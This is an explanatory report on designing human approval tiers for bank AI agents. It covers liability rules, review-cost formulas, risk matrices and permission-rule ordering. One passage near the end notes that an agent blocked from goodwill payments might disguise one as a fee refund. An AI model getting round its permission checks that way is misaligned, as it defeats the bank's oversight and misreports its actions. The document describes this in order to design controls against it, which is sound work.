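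After launch, the bank can compare error rates, refusals and waiting times for customers flagged as vulnerable and those who aren't. The unflagged group will include vulnerable people the bank hasn't identified, so the comparison may understate any difference. Comparing customers with low and high balances is a useful second check because it doesn't rely on anyone disclosing a problem.

The agent's messages need testing too. National Law Review describes a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tried the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. The consumers found it clearer. Other firms assumed that their AI's output was clear without checking whether different groups understood it.

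### The argument over vulnerability flags

Critics of flags object that a list of vulnerable customers is itself sensitive. British data protection law gives health information extra protection but allows some use of it to protect the economic well-being of people at risk. A bank can reduce the problem by recording the help a customer needs instead of the reason for it. For example, the software can choose a tier from the note "Call before closing the account", which reveals no diagnosis. Some notes, such as "Needs a sign-language interpreter", still reveal a disability, so the bank also has to limit who can read the record. If a customer's partner controls her money, a flag that he can see on their joint account could put her in danger.

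British banks have to keep some records of customers' vulnerability. Rules that the FCA finalised in December 2025 require complaints reports to cover it, according to the Financial Reporter trade article *What's your duty of care?* Banks also need the information to decide some fraud claims, because UK reimbursement rules give vulnerable victims more protection.

The risk of wrong inferences is a stronger objection, at least to using signals. A language model might treat poor spelling as a sign of low capability, or payments to a pharmacy as a sign of serious illness. Mills warns that data used in complex models can act as a proxy for vulnerability, so some people could face higher prices or reduced access because of patterns linked to disadvantage. A bank can limit the damage by never using an inferred signal to set prices or decide on credit. Instead, the agent can ask, "Would you like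 to talk to someone about this?" If the guess was wrong, the customer says no, and the software deletes the signal. This doesn't help people the model doesn't flag, so harmful actions still need a cautious default.

Flags can also make service slower for the people they are meant to protect. Suppose the customer with £350 reports the duplicate repayment on Tuesday evening. The agent would normally refund her at once, but the software holds the refund until Thursday because she has a flag, so her rent payment fails on Wednesday. The FCA's examples of poor practice include excluding vulnerable customers by default and putting them through inflexible automated journeys.

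The bank can avoid most of this by making the flag's effect depend on what the action does. When an action takes away money, credit or access, a flag can move it to a stricter tier. When an action returns money to the customer's own account, it should stay in the same tier as it would for any other customer. If the refund needs approval, the flag should move it to the front of the queue. With eight-minute reviews and ten reviewers, putting 30 flagged cases first would delay the rest by about 24 minutes.

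What a customer says in a conversation can move her case up the queue, but it shouldn't remove the approval for a payment to another bank. A thief posing as the customer could also claim to be facing eviction.

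## How loss-allocation rules affect the tiers

Loss-allocation rules determine whether the customer, her bank, the recipient's bank or sometimes another company pays when a payment goes wrong. They affect the tiers because the break-even formula uses the amount lost, and a bank can count either its own loss or everyone's. The two amounts are usually close when the bank's own AI agent makes a mistake, but they can differ widely when a thief tricks a customer into paying or the customer's own agent makes the payment.

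The table shows who usually pays when a transfer from a consumer's account goes wrong.

| | Bank's agent makes a mistake | Thief tricks the customer into paying | Customer's own agent makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The bank | The two banks, up to £85,000 | Unsettled |
| EU | The bank | The customer. Under a new regulation, her bank would pay if the thief posed as the bank | Unsettled |
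| US | The bank | The customer | Unsettled, but some banks' new terms put the loss on the customer |
| Singapore | The bank | The customer | Unsettled |

### When the bank's own agent makes a mistake

Suppose a customer asks her bank to send her landlord £200 and the agent sends £2,000. UK and EU payment law makes the bank responsible for carrying out her instruction correctly. The bank has to restore her account to where it would have been without the error and cover any resulting charges and interest. She has to report the error without undue delay, and within 13 months at most. If the agent makes a payment she never asked for, the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day.

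The main exception is when the customer gives the wrong account number. If the bank uses that number, the law treats the payment as correct, although the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If the customer gave the right number and the agent changed a digit, the bank bears the loss. The log should therefore keep both the customer's original message and the agent's call.

In the US, Regulation E covers most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. A customer has 60 days after the bank sends her statement to report an error on it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wires and many business payments. Under Article 4A, a bank that sends $20,000 on an order for $2,000 can charge the customer only $2,000 and has to recover the rest from the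 recipient.

The bank might not bear the whole loss. If the agent pays a supplier late and the business customer loses a contract, Article 4A normally entitles the customer to interest but not to lost profits, unless the bank agreed in writing to cover them.

A bank can't avoid its duties to customers by buying the agent from a supplier. The Straits Times reported that when MAS issued its October 2026 Guidelines, it said financial institutions in Singapore remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate. The bank may have a claim against the supplier, but the customer doesn't have to wait for that claim to be resolved.

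### When a thief tricks the customer

Many banks use software to screen customers' payments for fraud. Suppose a thief posing as a builder persuades a customer to send him £2,000, and the bank's AI agent releases the payment instead of holding it.

Under UK rules that began in October 2024, a scammed customer's bank has to refund her up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money pays half. Refunds are due within five business days except in exceptional cases, according to Ramsey's Which? article *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself from the scam. The bank owes the refund even if its AI agent had no way to spot the scam.

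Banks now refund 97% of claims that fall within the reimbursement rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The rules don't cover card payments, payments abroad or transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and people scammed through those payments have few other ways to make the bank pay. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of a Barclays customer who had sent £700,000 to thieves in the United Arab Emirates. It held that a bank normally has to follow a customer's clear instruction and has no duty to find out whether somebody has deceived the customer.

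The UK rules did not change in substance during 2026. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The listed topics include claims that take longer than 35 business days and how banks judge whether a customer was careful enough, but not the reimbursement cap or the equal split between sending and receiving banks.

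In the EU, payment users bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, according to European Banking Authority and European Central Bank figures cited in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). The new Payment Services Regulation would require a bank to refund a customer deceived by a thief posing as that bank, if she promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank would have to prove any fraud or gross negligence on her part, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Customers deceived by a fake police officer or a fake investment would have no such right to a refund.

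The regulation was not yet law when the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament's final vote was provisionally due on 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). If the regulation is then published by the end of March 2027, the refund right will start between November 2028 and January 2029.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses from certain phishing scams in a fixed order. The bank pays if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts or imposing a 12-hour wait before high-risk activities, as Chambers describes. If the bank met all its duties, the telecoms company pays if it failed to block scam text messages. Otherwise the customer bears the loss. The framework covers payments that a thief makes with stolen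 login details, not payments that customers make themselves. In the first half of 2026, victims moved the money themselves in over 80% of reported scams, according to The Business Times' *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*.

American law has a similar gap. If a thief steals a customer's password and sends $2,000 from her account, Regulation E treats the payment as unauthorised and the bank bears most or all of the loss. If he persuades her to send the money herself, the payment is authorised and she usually bears all of the loss. Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, has required refunds for some impostor scams since 2023, but no federal law requires them.

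### When the customer's own agent pays

Some customers now give their bank password to another company's AI agent, such as Meta's assistant Muse, so it can pay bills or move their savings. If that agent sends £2,000 to the wrong account, the law doesn't clearly settle who pays.

In October 2026 several large American banks restricted customer-directed AI agents. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup don't let them log in with a customer's credentials, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). The Paypers (2026) reported that Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. The banks probably have motives besides liability, since agents could also move customers' idle money into higher-interest accounts, which would be expensive for the banks.

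Chase's new terms, effective from January 2027, treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Wells Fargo, which has not blocked agents outright, introduced similar terms in November 2026. It is unclear how far such terms can be enforced. Customers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E, but it already treats a payment as authorised if it comes from a person to whom the customer gave her login, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Whether software can count as a "person" under this rule is unsettled. The courts may not have to decide soon, because there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

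British law is no clearer. The Treasury raised liability for agents' payments in a consultation that closed in October 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that the traditional law on agents assumes the agent is a legal person (Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View*, 2026). In Singapore, the head of MAS asked in November who would be responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions (Head Topics' *MAS warns against sharing bank login details with AI agents*). MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check whom an agent represents and what it may do. Mastercard and Google have designed a record of the customer's original instructions that travels with the payment (The Business Times). Such records would help show whether the agent did what the customer asked, but they wouldn't settle who pays if it didn't.

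A bank's own agent may also have to deal with these agents, since some have reportedly contacted banks' customer service centres. Until the law is clearer, the bank's software should confirm with the customer herself before its agent acts on another agent's request to move money.

### One £2,000 error under two rules

A bank that tiers by its own expected loss will review fewer payments where customers bear the loss. To include this in the break-even formula, let s be the share of the loss that the bank bears. Review then saves the bank money when

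p × d × s × V > c

and the bank's own threshold is

V* = c / (p × d × s)

Suppose 1% of the payments to new payees that the agent would release are scams, a review costs £4, and reviewers catch 80% of the scams. Reviewing a £2,000 payment then prevents £16 of loss on average. The table leaves out the excess and any money recovered from the thief.

| What the bank counts | Bank's share (s) | Average saving from a review | Threshold | Tier for a £2,000 payment |
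|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss, where the customer pays | 0 | £0 | None | Log |
| Its own loss, where two banks split the refund | 0.5 | £8 | £1,000 | Hold |
| Everyone's loss | 1 | £16 | £500 | Hold |

The thief takes £2,000 in every row. The customer is worse off when she isn't refunded, but in that case the bank has no reason to review her payment.

Leaving out recovery makes little difference. Frontier Economics found that UK banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, and including this would raise the £500 threshold to about £595. Unclaimed losses matter more. In a survey that Frontier cites, only half of scam victims asked for their money back. If that halved what a UK bank paid, its share would fall to a quarter and its threshold would rise to £2,000. The excess also reduces the bank's share of small scams, because a bank that deducts the full £100 pays nothing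 on a £90 claim.

A bank's alert threshold can matter to a customer when the bank doesn't bear the loss. In a Singapore case reported by Toh (2026) in *Phishing scam victim loses $3,456 claim against bank after failing to act*, a thief made 22 payments with a man's credit card, each under S$200. The man received no alerts because the bank's default setting sent them only for payments above S$500. A tribunal ruled that he had to bear the remaining S$3,456 because he had ignored earlier messages that someone had added his card to Apple Pay. A bank that counted only its own loss would have had no reason to lower the threshold after this case, though nothing in the report suggests that this bank chose S$500 because customers might bear the loss.

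### What happened when UK banks became liable

The UK refund rules partly test whether banks respond to their own losses. Some banks had already refunded many victims voluntarily, but the duty to pay half of each refund was new for receiving banks. Frontier Economics compared payment firms before and after the change. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. One firm called the refund duty "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

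Overall, the value of scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group, and the firms with the worst records also had the most room to improve.

Meanwhile, some losses not covered by the refund rules grew. Frontier estimates that scam payments abroad from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and payments to crypto exchanges from about £59 million to £153 million. Thieves may have switched to payments that banks guarded less closely, or banks may have shifted prevention spending away from these payments. Crypto scams were already growing, so the refund rules probably explain only part of the crypto increase.

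Figures from UK Finance also make the overall fall less certain. It recorded £316 million of losses to authorised push payment fraud in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance counts cases when banks close them and includes payments outside the rules, while Frontier counts scams when they happen. Frontier attributes the 2025 rise in UK Finance's figures largely to old investment scams that victims reported late. That explanation weakens as more of the cases date from after October 2024.

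Liability also has less effect if a firm can pass it on. Payment firms that serve businesses often charge refund costs to their clients, which removes their financial incentive to prevent fraud, according to Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms*.

### Fines, complaints and redress

A missed scam can cost the bank money even where the customer bears the loss, because the customer may complain, win compensation through an ombudsman or move to another bank. Firms told Frontier Economics that they also fought fraud to protect consumers, keep customers' trust and avoid the cost of handling claims.

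Suppose one victim in five complains, each complaint costs £300 to handle, and the bank ends up compensating a quarter of those who complain in full. On a £2,000 scam, the average cost to the bank is

0.2 × £300 + 0.2 × 0.25 × £2,000 = £160

Suppose the bank also misses 1,000 scams a year and has a 1% chance each year of a £10 million fine for poor controls. That adds £100 per missed scam, for a total of £260. A review now saves the bank 0.01 × 0.8 × £260 = £2.08, still less than the £4 it costs. The review would pay for itself only if each missed scam cost the bank at least £500, about twice the current total.

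These figures are invented, and the gap could disappear at a bank with more complaints or a stricter regulator. But a customer who never complains adds nothing to complaint costs, however badly the scam hurts her. Fines usually follow a pattern of failures, often years later, so they are a poor guide to whether an agent should release a single payment.

### Whether liability is a fair guide

Supporters of own-loss tiering can reply that legislators place liability on whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply. On this view, if the customer bears the loss, she was presumably in the best position to avoid the scam, and the bank wastes £4 by reviewing her payment.

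Some of the rules do follow this principle. UK receiving banks pay half because they can detect the accounts that thieves use. In 2022, while designing Singapore's framework, MAS said that each party's share of a loss would depend on whether and how it had failed in its responsibilities (ZDNet's *Singapore urges shared responsibility in preventing online scams*). The lawyer Scott McInnes, interviewed by Ifrim (2026) in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, expects the new EU rules to tie liability more closely to preventive duties.

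A bank's liability often differs between payments it can stop equally well, so it doesn't consistently track the bank's power to prevent losses. A bank can hold a £2,000 payment to France as easily as one to Leeds, but the UK refund rules cover only the payment to Leeds. Under the new EU regulation, the bank would pay if the thief claimed to be from the bank but not if he claimed to be from the police, although the payment may look the same to the agent in both cases.

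The UK's £85,000 cap is another exception, because a bank is no less able to stop a payment above that amount than one below it. The Payment Systems Regulator originally planned a cap of £415,000 but reduced it after trade bodies lobbied for the lower figure (City AM's *Regulator confirms U-turn on maximum amount banks must refund fraud victims*). The practical effect is small, though, because only 411 of more than 250,000 cases in 2023 were above £85,000 (City AM's *UK regulator set to cut fraud refund limit but sticks by deadline*).

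Banks have their own objection to the UK rules. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026) reported UK Finance's complaint that only banks refund victims. UK Finance wants stronger obligations on the technology and telecoms companies whose services thieves use. If these companies could prevent many scams, as UK Finance suggests, the rules put too much of the loss on banks. That would be another reason not to treat liability as a measure of who can prevent the loss.

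Another argument for leaving losses with customers is that refunds would make them careless. The Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence of this, but only 24% of consumers in the survey cited by Frontier knew about the refund rules. Refunds can't make people careless if they don't know about them, so the result could change as more people learn about the rules.

Rules based on a list of duties create another problem for tiering actions by the bank's own losses. Under Singapore's framework, a bank that has sent the required alerts and met its other duties owes nothing, even if its agent then releases a payment that a reviewer would have stopped. The list works as a minimum, but a bank that set its tiers by liability would have no reason to do more.

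### Tiering by total harm

The alternative is total-harm tiering, in which the bank sets s to 1 and counts the whole loss, whoever bears it. The bank doesn't subtract a thief's gain from the victim's loss. This approach fits conduct rules such as the Consumer Duty better, because a bank can foresee harm to a customer whether or not it has to refund her.

Tiering actions by total harm costs the bank money. Suppose a UK bank's agent releases 1,000 payments a day between £500 and £1,000, averaging £750, and 1% are scams. Reviewing them all costs £4,000 and stops eight of the ten scams, preventing £6,000 in losses. The bank saves only £3,000 in refunds, because the receiving banks would have paid the other half. The reviews therefore leave it £1,000 a day worse off, although everyone together is £2,000 better off. A competitor that tiers by its own losses alone can avoid that cost.

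This gives regulators a reason to test how banks set their thresholds, and banks a reason to look for cheaper checks. If the software could warn customers and send only the riskiest 300 payments to staff, the reviews would cost £1,200. If those 300 included at least four of the ten scams, reviewers would stop at least £2,400 of losses on average, and the bank's half would cover the cost.

The bank still needs to know who bears each loss so that it can set aside money for refunds and tell customers about their rights, but it should not use that information to set the tier. A European bank that tiers by total harm would already hold a suspicious £2,000 payment for review, without waiting for the new refund right to make the review worthwhile.

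## Combining the scores into an approval matrix

A bank can measure the money at stake in pounds and the recoverable share as a percentage, but the impact of a missed rent payment on a customer has no natural unit. The usual solution is to score each measure from 1 to 4 and combine the scores into an action tier. The method used to combine them can determine whether a payment leaves the bank without human review.

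### Eight actions scored from 1 to 4

The scales and scores in this section are illustrative. The second measure is irreversibility rather than reversibility, so that a high score is bad on all three.

| Score | Value | Irreversibility | Customer impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to £100, or no money moves | The bank can undo it fully | Little or no harm |
| 2 | Up to £1,000 | The bank can undo it quickly, with some side effects | Inconvenience |
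| 3 | Up to £10,000 | The bank can undo only part of it, or only slowly | Missed payments, lost access or a privacy breach |
| 4 | Over £10,000 | Only an outsider can undo it, or nobody can | Harm that may last for months or years |

The value score uses the amount in the agent's instruction.

| Action | Value | Irreversibility | Customer impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25 fee refund | 1: small amount | 1: one ledger entry reverses it | 1: the customer gains |
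| £60 instant payment to a new payee | 1: small amount | 4: the recipient has to return it | 1: most customers can absorb the loss |
| £40,000 transfer between a customer's own accounts | 4: large amount | 1: the bank can move it back | 1: the customer still has the money |
| Fraud freeze | 1: no money moves | 2: one click lifts it, but payments may have failed | 3: rent may go unpaid |
| Account closure | 1: no money leaves the customer | 3: the bank may not be able to reopen it | 4: wages and bills may fail for weeks |
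| Default report to a credit bureau | 1: no money moves | 3: the bank can correct the entry but not the refused loans | 4: lenders can see it for six years |
| Credit-limit cut | 1: no money moves | 2: the bank can restore the limit but not a declined purchase | 3: the customer may rely on the credit |
| Statement sent to an outside address | 1: no money moves | 4: the recipient has read it | 3: it exposes private spending |

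Before combining the scores, the bank should write down the tier it thinks each action needs, so that it can check the method's results against those judgments. The refund and the own-account transfer need only a log entry. The agent should start a freeze at once and notify someone who has to confirm it by a deadline. A person should approve closures, default reports and cuts to credit that the customer uses. The agent should never send a statement to an address that isn't on the customer's record.

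The £60 payment is the hardest case because a £4 review costs more than it saves on one such payment, but a thief can make many of them. The table below puts it in the hold tier, although a short delay and a running total could replace the reviewer.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the highest score

Suppose the bank uses these cut-offs:

- For the sum, 3–4 means log, 5–6 means notify and 7 or more means hold.
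- For the product, 1–4 means log, 5–8 means notify and 9 or more means hold.
- For the highest score, 1 means log, 2 means notify and 3 or 4 means hold.

| Action | Tier wanted | Sum | Product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25 fee refund | Log | 3: log | 1: log | 1: log |
| £60 payment to a new payee | Hold | 6: notify | 4: log | 4: hold |
| £40,000 own-account transfer | Log | 6: notify | 4: log | 4: hold |
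| Fraud freeze | Notify | 6: notify | 6: notify | 3: hold |
| Account closure | Hold | 8: hold | 12: hold | 4: hold |
| Default report | Hold | 8: hold | 12: hold | 4: hold |
| Credit-limit cut | Hold | 6: notify | 6: notify | 3: hold |
| Statement to an outside address | Forbid | 8: hold | 12: hold | 4: hold |

Adding the scores gives the wanted tier for four of the eight actions, and the other two methods each do so for five. Different cut-offs wouldn't fix this, because four actions have a sum of 6 but need three different tiers. The £60 payment and the £40,000 transfer get the same result under every method, because none of them depends on which measure scored 4. The statement and the account closure also tie under every method.

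Giving irreversibility double weight would separate the £60 payment from the transfer. No weighting can separate the freeze from the credit-limit cut, because they have the same score on all three measures. Those measures don't account for harm from delay. A thief may take more money while a freeze waits for approval, whereas a limit cut can wait until Monday, so the two actions need different tiers.

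Multiplying the scores produces the most dangerous error, because the £60 payment goes out without anyone being told. Low scores on two measures can offset a 4, the worst possible score, on the third. Of the 64 possible combinations, 37 include at least one 4, and nine of those have a product below 9.

Taking the highest score holds 56 of the 64 combinations for staff approval, including a customer's transfer to her own savings account. This looks safer, but it also holds the freeze from the earlier example, where waiting for approval cost far more than freezing first.

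### Fixed rules applied in order

The software can check a list of rules, starting with the strictest, and apply the first one that matches, instead of calculating a total.

| Order | Tier | Rule | Actions it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbid | Customer data would go to an address that isn't on the customer's record | Statement |
| 2 | Hold | Irreversibility is 4, customer impact is 3 or 4 (except for a fraud freeze), or over £10,000 would leave the customer's accounts | £60 payment, closure, default report, limit cut |
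| 3 | Notify | The action is a fraud freeze, and a person must confirm it by a deadline | Freeze |
| 4 | Log | The action is a fee refund of up to £50 or a transfer between the customer's own accounts | Refund, own-account transfer |
| 5 | Forbid | No earlier rule matches | None of the eight |

These rules give all eight actions the intended tier, but that proves little, because anyone can write rules to fit eight known cases. Their advantage is that they can use facts the scores leave out, such as who owns the receiving account. Staff can also see which rule held a payment, whereas they can't tell from a product of 12 what was wrong.

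The order in which rules are checked matters as much as the rules themselves. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and making a rule more specific doesn't change that order. A bank using the same order can't exempt freezes by adding a narrow rule after the hold rule, so the exception has to be inside the hold rule, as it is above.

Docker's agent software checks "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, then "ask" rules. Under that order, a rule allowing payments below £100 would release the £60 payment even if another rule required approval for all new payees. A bank that moves its matrix from one product to another therefore has to test it again.

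The first rule needs a principle behind it, or the forbidden list will only reflect recent worries. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that detecting a harm afterwards is not enough if the harm is irreversible and large enough to exceed the bank's risk appetite (the loss its board is prepared to accept). The bank should instead withhold the permission from the agent or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation and no agent. A very large payment to another bank could meet this test. The outside statement probably wouldn't, but the bank can still forbid it because the agent has no good reason to send one.

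### Known faults of risk matrices

Engineers and health officials have long used risk matrices, which usually sort hazards by frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a bank calls an error frequent if it happens more than 50 times a month and serious if it costs more than £50. One error happens 70 times a month at £5 each, or £350 in total. Another happens 40 times at £35 each, or £1,400 in total. A simple table rates the first error medium because it is frequent and the second low because it is neither frequent nor serious, even though the second costs the bank four times as much.

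Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Banks probably have this pattern, because they already check large payments more carefully.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the criticism on 12 infections that donated blood can carry, using Canadian data. More severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still correctly separated the low and medium risks among the real infections, although risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. To reproduce Cox's error, the researchers had to generate extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these cases, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. The researchers concluded that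 a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

A more basic problem with multiplying scores is that they are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Wolters Kluwer compares this to temperature, where 70 degrees is not twice as hot as 35, and criticises UK aviation safety guidance that appears to multiply such scores. In the scales above, £40,000 has a value score of 4 and £60 has a score of 1, although the first amount is about 670 times the second.

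The ranking of the same two actions can even depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst score. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes this fault in a summary of research on matrices in the oil industry. With 4 as the worst score, the £60 payment has a product of 4 and the freeze has 6, so the freeze looks riskier. If the bank reverses the scales so that 1 is worst, the payment gets 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 and the freeze gets 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A lower product now means higher risk, so the payment looks riskier.

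Score boundaries also create jumps. Adding a pound to a £10,000 payment moves its value score from 3 to 4, which raises the product of its scores by a third, but increasing the payment from £10,001 to £5 million leaves the value score at 4. Fixed rules have boundaries too, but the software can compare the actual amount with each boundary and add up payments that stay just below it.

Adding or multiplying the scores can also count the same harm twice, because customer impact includes the time needed to put things right, which overlaps with irreversibility. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, separates what an action does, such as transferring $500 or $500,000, from conditions such as whether anyone can undo it. A bank could similarly score customer impact as if it will find the error the next day, and count slow or partial recovery only in the irreversibility score.

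Cox also points out that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings. If one employee gives the £60 payment a customer impact of 2, its sum rises to 7 and its tier changes from notify to hold. Two people should therefore score each action separately and discuss any difference.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the scores with real quantities and probabilities. This works well for payments, where the bank can estimate the amount, the error rate and the recoverable share. It works less well for an account closure or a disclosed address, because the bank would have to assign a monetary value to the customer's fear, and the result would look more precise than it is. A sensible compromise is to set money thresholds with the break-even formula, use the scores to identify actions that need discussion, and assign tiers by fixed rules.

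### Published tier schemes

The closest published schemes to this matrix come from technology vendors. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers by impact and reversibility. Actions that are "high-risk or irreversible" need approval, so the £60 payment would need it too. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway before the agent can act, and its own products do this.

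In *Agentic AI in Banking*, Vorster (2026) reports that Rachael Hadaway of FICO, which sells decision software to banks, uses a grid of reversibility against customer or financial impact. The agent acts alone when an action is easy to reverse and low in impact, and people keep control when it is hard to reverse and high in impact. She contrasts a wrong fraud decline that the bank corrects within minutes with a wrong account closure that takes weeks to reverse. The article doesn't explain how to handle actions that are hard to reverse but low in impact, such as the £60 payment.

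IMDA published a scheme that the automation company Dayos uses for internal IT requests. It has the same gap, with no tier for requests that are mild but irreversible. An engineer must approve the agent's work on requests that are moderately severe and partly reversible, which make up about 30%. The agent doesn't handle the most severe 10%, such as changes to security or permissions.

Official bodies have left firms to define the tiers. IMDA's guidance suggests human approval for irreversible, high-stakes or atypical actions. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a chosen amount. SAFR's four outcomes resemble tiers, but each institution has to supply the rules that determine which outcome applies.

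Banks have published less. A case study in the IMDA framework describes agents at Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, that draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents have no decision authority, and staff validate and approve the memos. In *Agentic AI is here*, Panchmatia (2025), the data chief at DBS, writes that people at the bank set the thresholds at which risky transactions trigger a warning to the customer. He mentions escalation paths but gives no table of actions and tiers. These accounts are therefore poor evidence of how banks treat agents that move money.

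Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed scale in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft that sorts agent actions into 12 classes, mainly by reversibility. They rate placing a hold or blocking a card as partially reversible, contacting a customer as hard to reverse, moving funds as irreversible, and filing a suspicious-activity report as irreversible "with legal effect". A bank would need to divide these classes into finer rows, because the £60 payment and the £40,000 transfer could both count as moving funds.

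*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, applies irreversibility before any other factor. It assigns 0.20 to a database entry with a rollback, 0.80 to an external message and 0.90 to a committed financial transaction, and says users should change these defaults where their own systems make reversal easier. A bank could therefore assign 0.20 to the own-account transfer and 0.90 to the £60 payment, which would separate the two actions that tied under the simpler methods. The paper's other weights suit insurers better than banks because, for financial tasks, half the weight goes to attribution, which matters for settling claims.

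*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also scores reversibility, in three steps, but it rates whole agents, so it is more useful for a materiality tier than for an action tier.

### Context that raises a tier

The three scores measure the harm if an action is wrong, while context can show that the action is more likely to be wrong. Wei You Pan's article in The Business Times lists uncertainty alongside customer impact, value and reversibility, and gives a large transfer to a new counterparty as an example of a decision that needs human judgement.

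The break-even formula shows how much context can matter. Suppose one ordinary payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the odds of fraud are four times as high for a payment at an unusual time and ten times as high for a payment to a new payee. Assume also that the two signals are independent, a review costs £4, reviewers catch 80% of frauds and the bank recovers nothing.

| Context | Chance of fraud | Break-even threshold |
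|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.1% | £5,000 |
| Unusual time | 0.4% | About £1,250 |
| New payee | 1% | About £500 |
| Unusual time and new payee | 3.8% | About £130 |

An unusual time is a weak signal by itself, because many honest customers work nights. It is more useful to lower a threshold at 3 a.m. than to hold every payment. If the matrix already has a separate row for new payees, the software shouldn't raise the tier again because the payee is new.

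Conflicting data is a much stronger signal. If the agent proposes paying £4,800 on an invoice for £480, or the account number differs from the one on file for that supplier, the software should hold the payment whatever the amount.

Context can also change the tier of an action that is usually harmless. A thief who has taken over an account may move the customer's savings into her current account before sending them elsewhere. The £40,000 transfer should therefore go to a person if somebody changed the customer's phone number the day before.

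These signals should only make a tier stricter. Otherwise, a thief could try to imitate whatever context loosens it. Protective actions need an exception, since delaying a fraud freeze because of the unusual hour would help the thief.

### Actions the matrix doesn't list

The last rule in the list forbids any action that no earlier rule matches. Hsu and colleagues require each deployment to list its permitted and prohibited actions. In their scheme, a claim that an agent is reliable fails if the agent's permissions go beyond the permitted list, so an action on neither list is not permitted.

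Software should distinguish an unknown action from a known action with missing details. If a developer adds a tool for changing a customer's date of birth, the software should reject calls to that tool until the bank has scored the action. If a payment arrives without the payee's name, the software can hold it, because staff know how to deal with payments and may be able to supply the name.

A strict default will block some useful work, so the bank should log every rejection and look for recurring requests, which probably need their own row in the matrix. It should also check whether the agent is getting the result of a blocked action another way. For example, an agent that can't make goodwill payments might record one as a fee refund, unless the software checks that the fee exists.

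The bank also needs a default for unanswered approval requests. AWS recommends passing them to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe outcome. For a payment to a stranger, the safe outcome is usually not to send it. A refund the customer needs for rent should go to a second reviewer, because refusing it could cause the harm the review was supposed to prevent.

### Testing a draft on past transactions

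A bank can test a draft matrix on past actions with known outcomes. The test should use only information available at the time of each action. If it includes a fraud marker placed on the payee a month later, the draft will look far better than it is.

Suppose a bank tests three drafts on 100,000 past actions, including 400 known errors. The results below are invented.

| Draft | Actions held | Known errors held | Review cost |
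|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 5,000 | 180 | £20,000 |
| Fixed rules in order | 6,000 | 300 | £24,000 |
| Highest score | 30,000 | 340 | £120,000 |

The fixed rules hold 120 more errors for review than multiplying the scores does, at an extra cost of £4,000. Taking the highest score holds another 40 errors for an extra £96,000. If reviewers catch 80% of those 40, each additional error stopped costs £3,000, so taking the highest score is worthwhile only if these errors would each do more than £3,000 of harm on average.

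Staff should also read the 100 errors that the fixed rules would release. If 99 are wrong refunds and one is a wrong closure, the bank may need a new rule about closures, even though it would hardly change the total. Moving each boundary up and down by 10% shows which tiers depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The bank should then test the final draft on data from a later period that nobody used to write the rules.

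Past data omits errors that nobody found, so the bank needs to audit a random sample of the actions the draft matrix would release. The data also comes mostly from work by staff, whose mistakes are more scattered than an agent's. The bank can therefore add artificial cases that repeat one fault, such as the same misread clause in a quarter of refunds.

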